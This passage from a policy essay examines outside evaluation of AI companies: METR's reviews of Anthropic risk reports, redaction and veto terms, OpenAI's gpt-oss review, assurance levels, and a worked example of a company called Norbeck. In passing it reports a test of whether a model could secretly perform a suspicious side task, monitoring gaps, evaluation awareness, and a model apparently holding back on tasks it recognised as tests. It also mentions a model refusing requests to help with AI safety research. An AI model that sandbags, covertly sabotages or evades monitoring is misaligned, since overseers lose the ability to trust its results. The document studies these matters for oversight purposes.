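### How private answers changed the grades

METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers changed its grades. It had found a significant issue with the evidence on whether training tasks rewarded the model for seeking power. Anthropic then shared more results from its automated scans of those tasks. The scans had failed on 4% of the tasks, but staff had done a basic check of those. METR downgraded the issue to minor.

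METR dropped another objection after Anthropic explained why Opus 4.6 refused fewer requests to help with AI safety research than earlier models had. Readers know that the explanation satisfied METR, but not what it was. They have to trust that Anthropic told the truth and left out nothing important, and that METR judged the explanation well.

Private evidence can also count against the company. Anthropic told METR about flaws in an experiment on whether the model could secretly carry out a suspicious side task. It was good news that the model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported, but METR now thought undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments were slightly more likely. Private details about how training had changed since Opus 4.5 also made METR doubt that the older model's good behaviour was strong evidence about the new one.

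Readers have to take less on trust if the company puts its answers in the public report. After seeing METR's first draft, Anthropic revised its report, and METR removed two significant issues, six minor ones and one that Anthropic had already resolved privately from its review. METR published both versions of the review, so readers can see which criticisms it removed. The OPCW does something similar by keeping the host's comments separate from the inspectors' findings.

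### When the company removes the best evidence

The redactions in November 2026 were much more serious. In its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

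*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report differed on how much AI had sped up the company's research. The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was about it.

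Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The second reason is better than most, because faster progress at every company could be dangerous. But legislators deciding whether to slow AI development need the same evidence, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

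Having someone else read the full report could reduce that reliance. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. A regulator or another evaluator who had read the full report could then tell the public whether METR's conclusions were reasonable.

### The publication terms of October 2026

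For the March review, Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing anything. METR described this veto as part of the pilot and wanted the veto to end. Anthropic asked for very little, and METR only reworded its description of one minor issue, which gave away too much about the model's training. METR could also tell people throughout that it was doing the review, so they would have been able to notice if it was never published.

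Anthropic had a veto over a review of its August risk report, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic removed nothing, and its feedback led to only minor changes. The veto did not stop the review from criticizing Anthropic's monitoring. But an evaluator who knows that a company can block a report may soften it in advance, and readers would be unable to tell.

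The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October for METR's embedded team include no veto, as Boero (2026) also reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic may remove only information in fixed categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

The reports METR published three weeks later describe a broader power to redact. In its review of the August report's section on automated research, METR stated that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information". METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. METR began work on these reports in August, so the new terms may not have fully applied to them.

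The difference matters because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Anthropic and METR should publish the full list of redaction categories and state that none of them covers a conclusion about risk. METR's right to call a redaction unjustified is also valuable, because METR can use it to embarrass the company without leaking the redacted information.

### Whether companies act on the findings

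In 2025 OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its safety testing of gpt-oss, a model whose weights it was about to publish. OpenAI had retrained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what an attacker could do with it. OpenAI could not take the weights back once it had published them, so the reviewers had to find any mistakes before the release.

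OpenAI reported in the model card that it had acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. Among other changes, it added a new test of whether the model could correct faulty laboratory procedures and clarified its assumptions about attackers' resources. It refused to drop an older test of the same skill from its criteria because it thought the test still provided useful evidence. METR published its own account of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up that October.

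The gpt-oss review produced a list of items that outsiders could check off, but it covered OpenAI's methods and gave no independent verdict on the model. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report did give verdicts, including that Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. It is harder to say what would count as adopting a verdict like that than adopting an item on a list.

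METR's March review also made specific recommendations, such as extending Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Code from 10% of its use to nearly all of it and doing more work on evaluation awareness. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on testing its monitoring systems and on the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. Anthropic may have written these sections because of METR's advice or for its own reasons, and a list like OpenAI's would have shown which.

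Clear responses are rare across the industry. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Casper and colleagues collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 179 as showing a significant risk, and for 154 of these (86%) they found no public record of the company making a specific and proportionate change in response. Government responses were little more common. The researchers could trace 40 of a wider group of 211 adverse findings into policy, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

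The 86% figure probably overstates how often companies do nothing, because they may fix problems quietly or without crediting the evaluator. But outsiders cannot check unannounced fixes. An evaluator could copy the OPCW's practice of asking for an explanation and reporting to a higher body if doubts remain. It would list its recommendations in the public report, give the company 30 days to respond to each, and publish which ones the company had carried out. If a fix involved a secret, the evaluator could confirm that the fix worked without describing it.

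### How much confidence a finding deserves

Two evaluators can both write "the risk is low" after doing very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference.

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more private information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
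- AAL-3 requires auditors to take still less for granted. It is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. It is not yet feasible either.

By these descriptions, the cases fall roughly as follows.

| Case | Main evidence | Approximate level | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss review, 2025 | OpenAI's draft and explanations of its methods | Below AAL-1 | Reviewers did not verify the results |
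| Opus 4.6 review, March 2026 | Unredacted report and private answers | AAL-1 | METR mostly relied on Anthropic's account |
| Review by Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report alone | AAL-1 at most | Evaluators gathered no further private evidence |
| Research speedup at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | METR did not try the unreleased models itself |
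| METR's embedded team | Access close to an employee's | Possibly AAL-2 | Anthropic withholds customer data and most architecture details |
| Norbeck | Sampled records, private interviews, secret tests and computing totals | AAL-2 in depth, but for one test | Evaluators did not assess the rest of the company |

The levels combine how deeply auditors look with how much of the company they cover, so a thorough check of one claim does not fit neatly into any of them. Norbeck's evaluator should therefore state the scope of the check as well as a level. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, because an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days.

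### Norbeck's public finding

Norbeck checks the draft for factual errors and asks the evaluator to remove four things. The evaluator applies METR's tests to each.

| What Norbeck wants removed | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers about hazardous methods | Remove | They could help someone make a weapon, and readers need only the score |
| The undeclared model's name and purpose | Remove | They are commercially sensitive and do not affect the finding |
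| Any mention that an undeclared model existed | Keep | Norbeck broke the rules, and rivals already assume that it has internal models |
| Its refusal to show the safety-training data | Keep | The refusal is embarrassing, but the data itself stays secret |

The evaluator also tells readers whether the missing information matters. METR did this at the start of its *Frontier Risk Report*, where it stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Norbeck's evaluator publishes the following:

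> Norbeck states that its current public model, N4-1012, is below the company's limit of 35% on tests of planning laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. The evaluator agrees, but the margin is small. With its safeguards off, N4-1012 solved 217 of 700 unpublished tasks, or 31% (95% confidence interval: about 28% to 34%). A secure enclave checks that Norbeck serves customers the same model. Norbeck declared a score of 20% for the previous model, N4-0914, but the evaluator's best estimate is 28%. A broken search tool and 40 tasks that closely matched the safety-training data explain part of the difference. N4-0914 also seems to have held back slightly on Norbeck's tasks because it recognised them as a test. Norbeck refused to show the evaluator its safety-training data. It searched the data for test tasks while the evaluator watched, but in a trial the search missed two of 30 planted tasks.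 Norbeck's engineers used an internal model for about two months before Norbeck declared it. Norbeck also failed to declare a test in which that model did not clearly score below the limit. The engineers have stopped using it until a larger test settles whether it is below the limit. The evaluator agreed to two redactions, one for public safety and one for commercial sensitivity. Neither affects its conclusions, and no member of the team dissented. This finding covers one kind of biological danger, not Norbeck's overall safety. It lapses if Norbeck changes the model without the agreed tests, or six months after the last full test.
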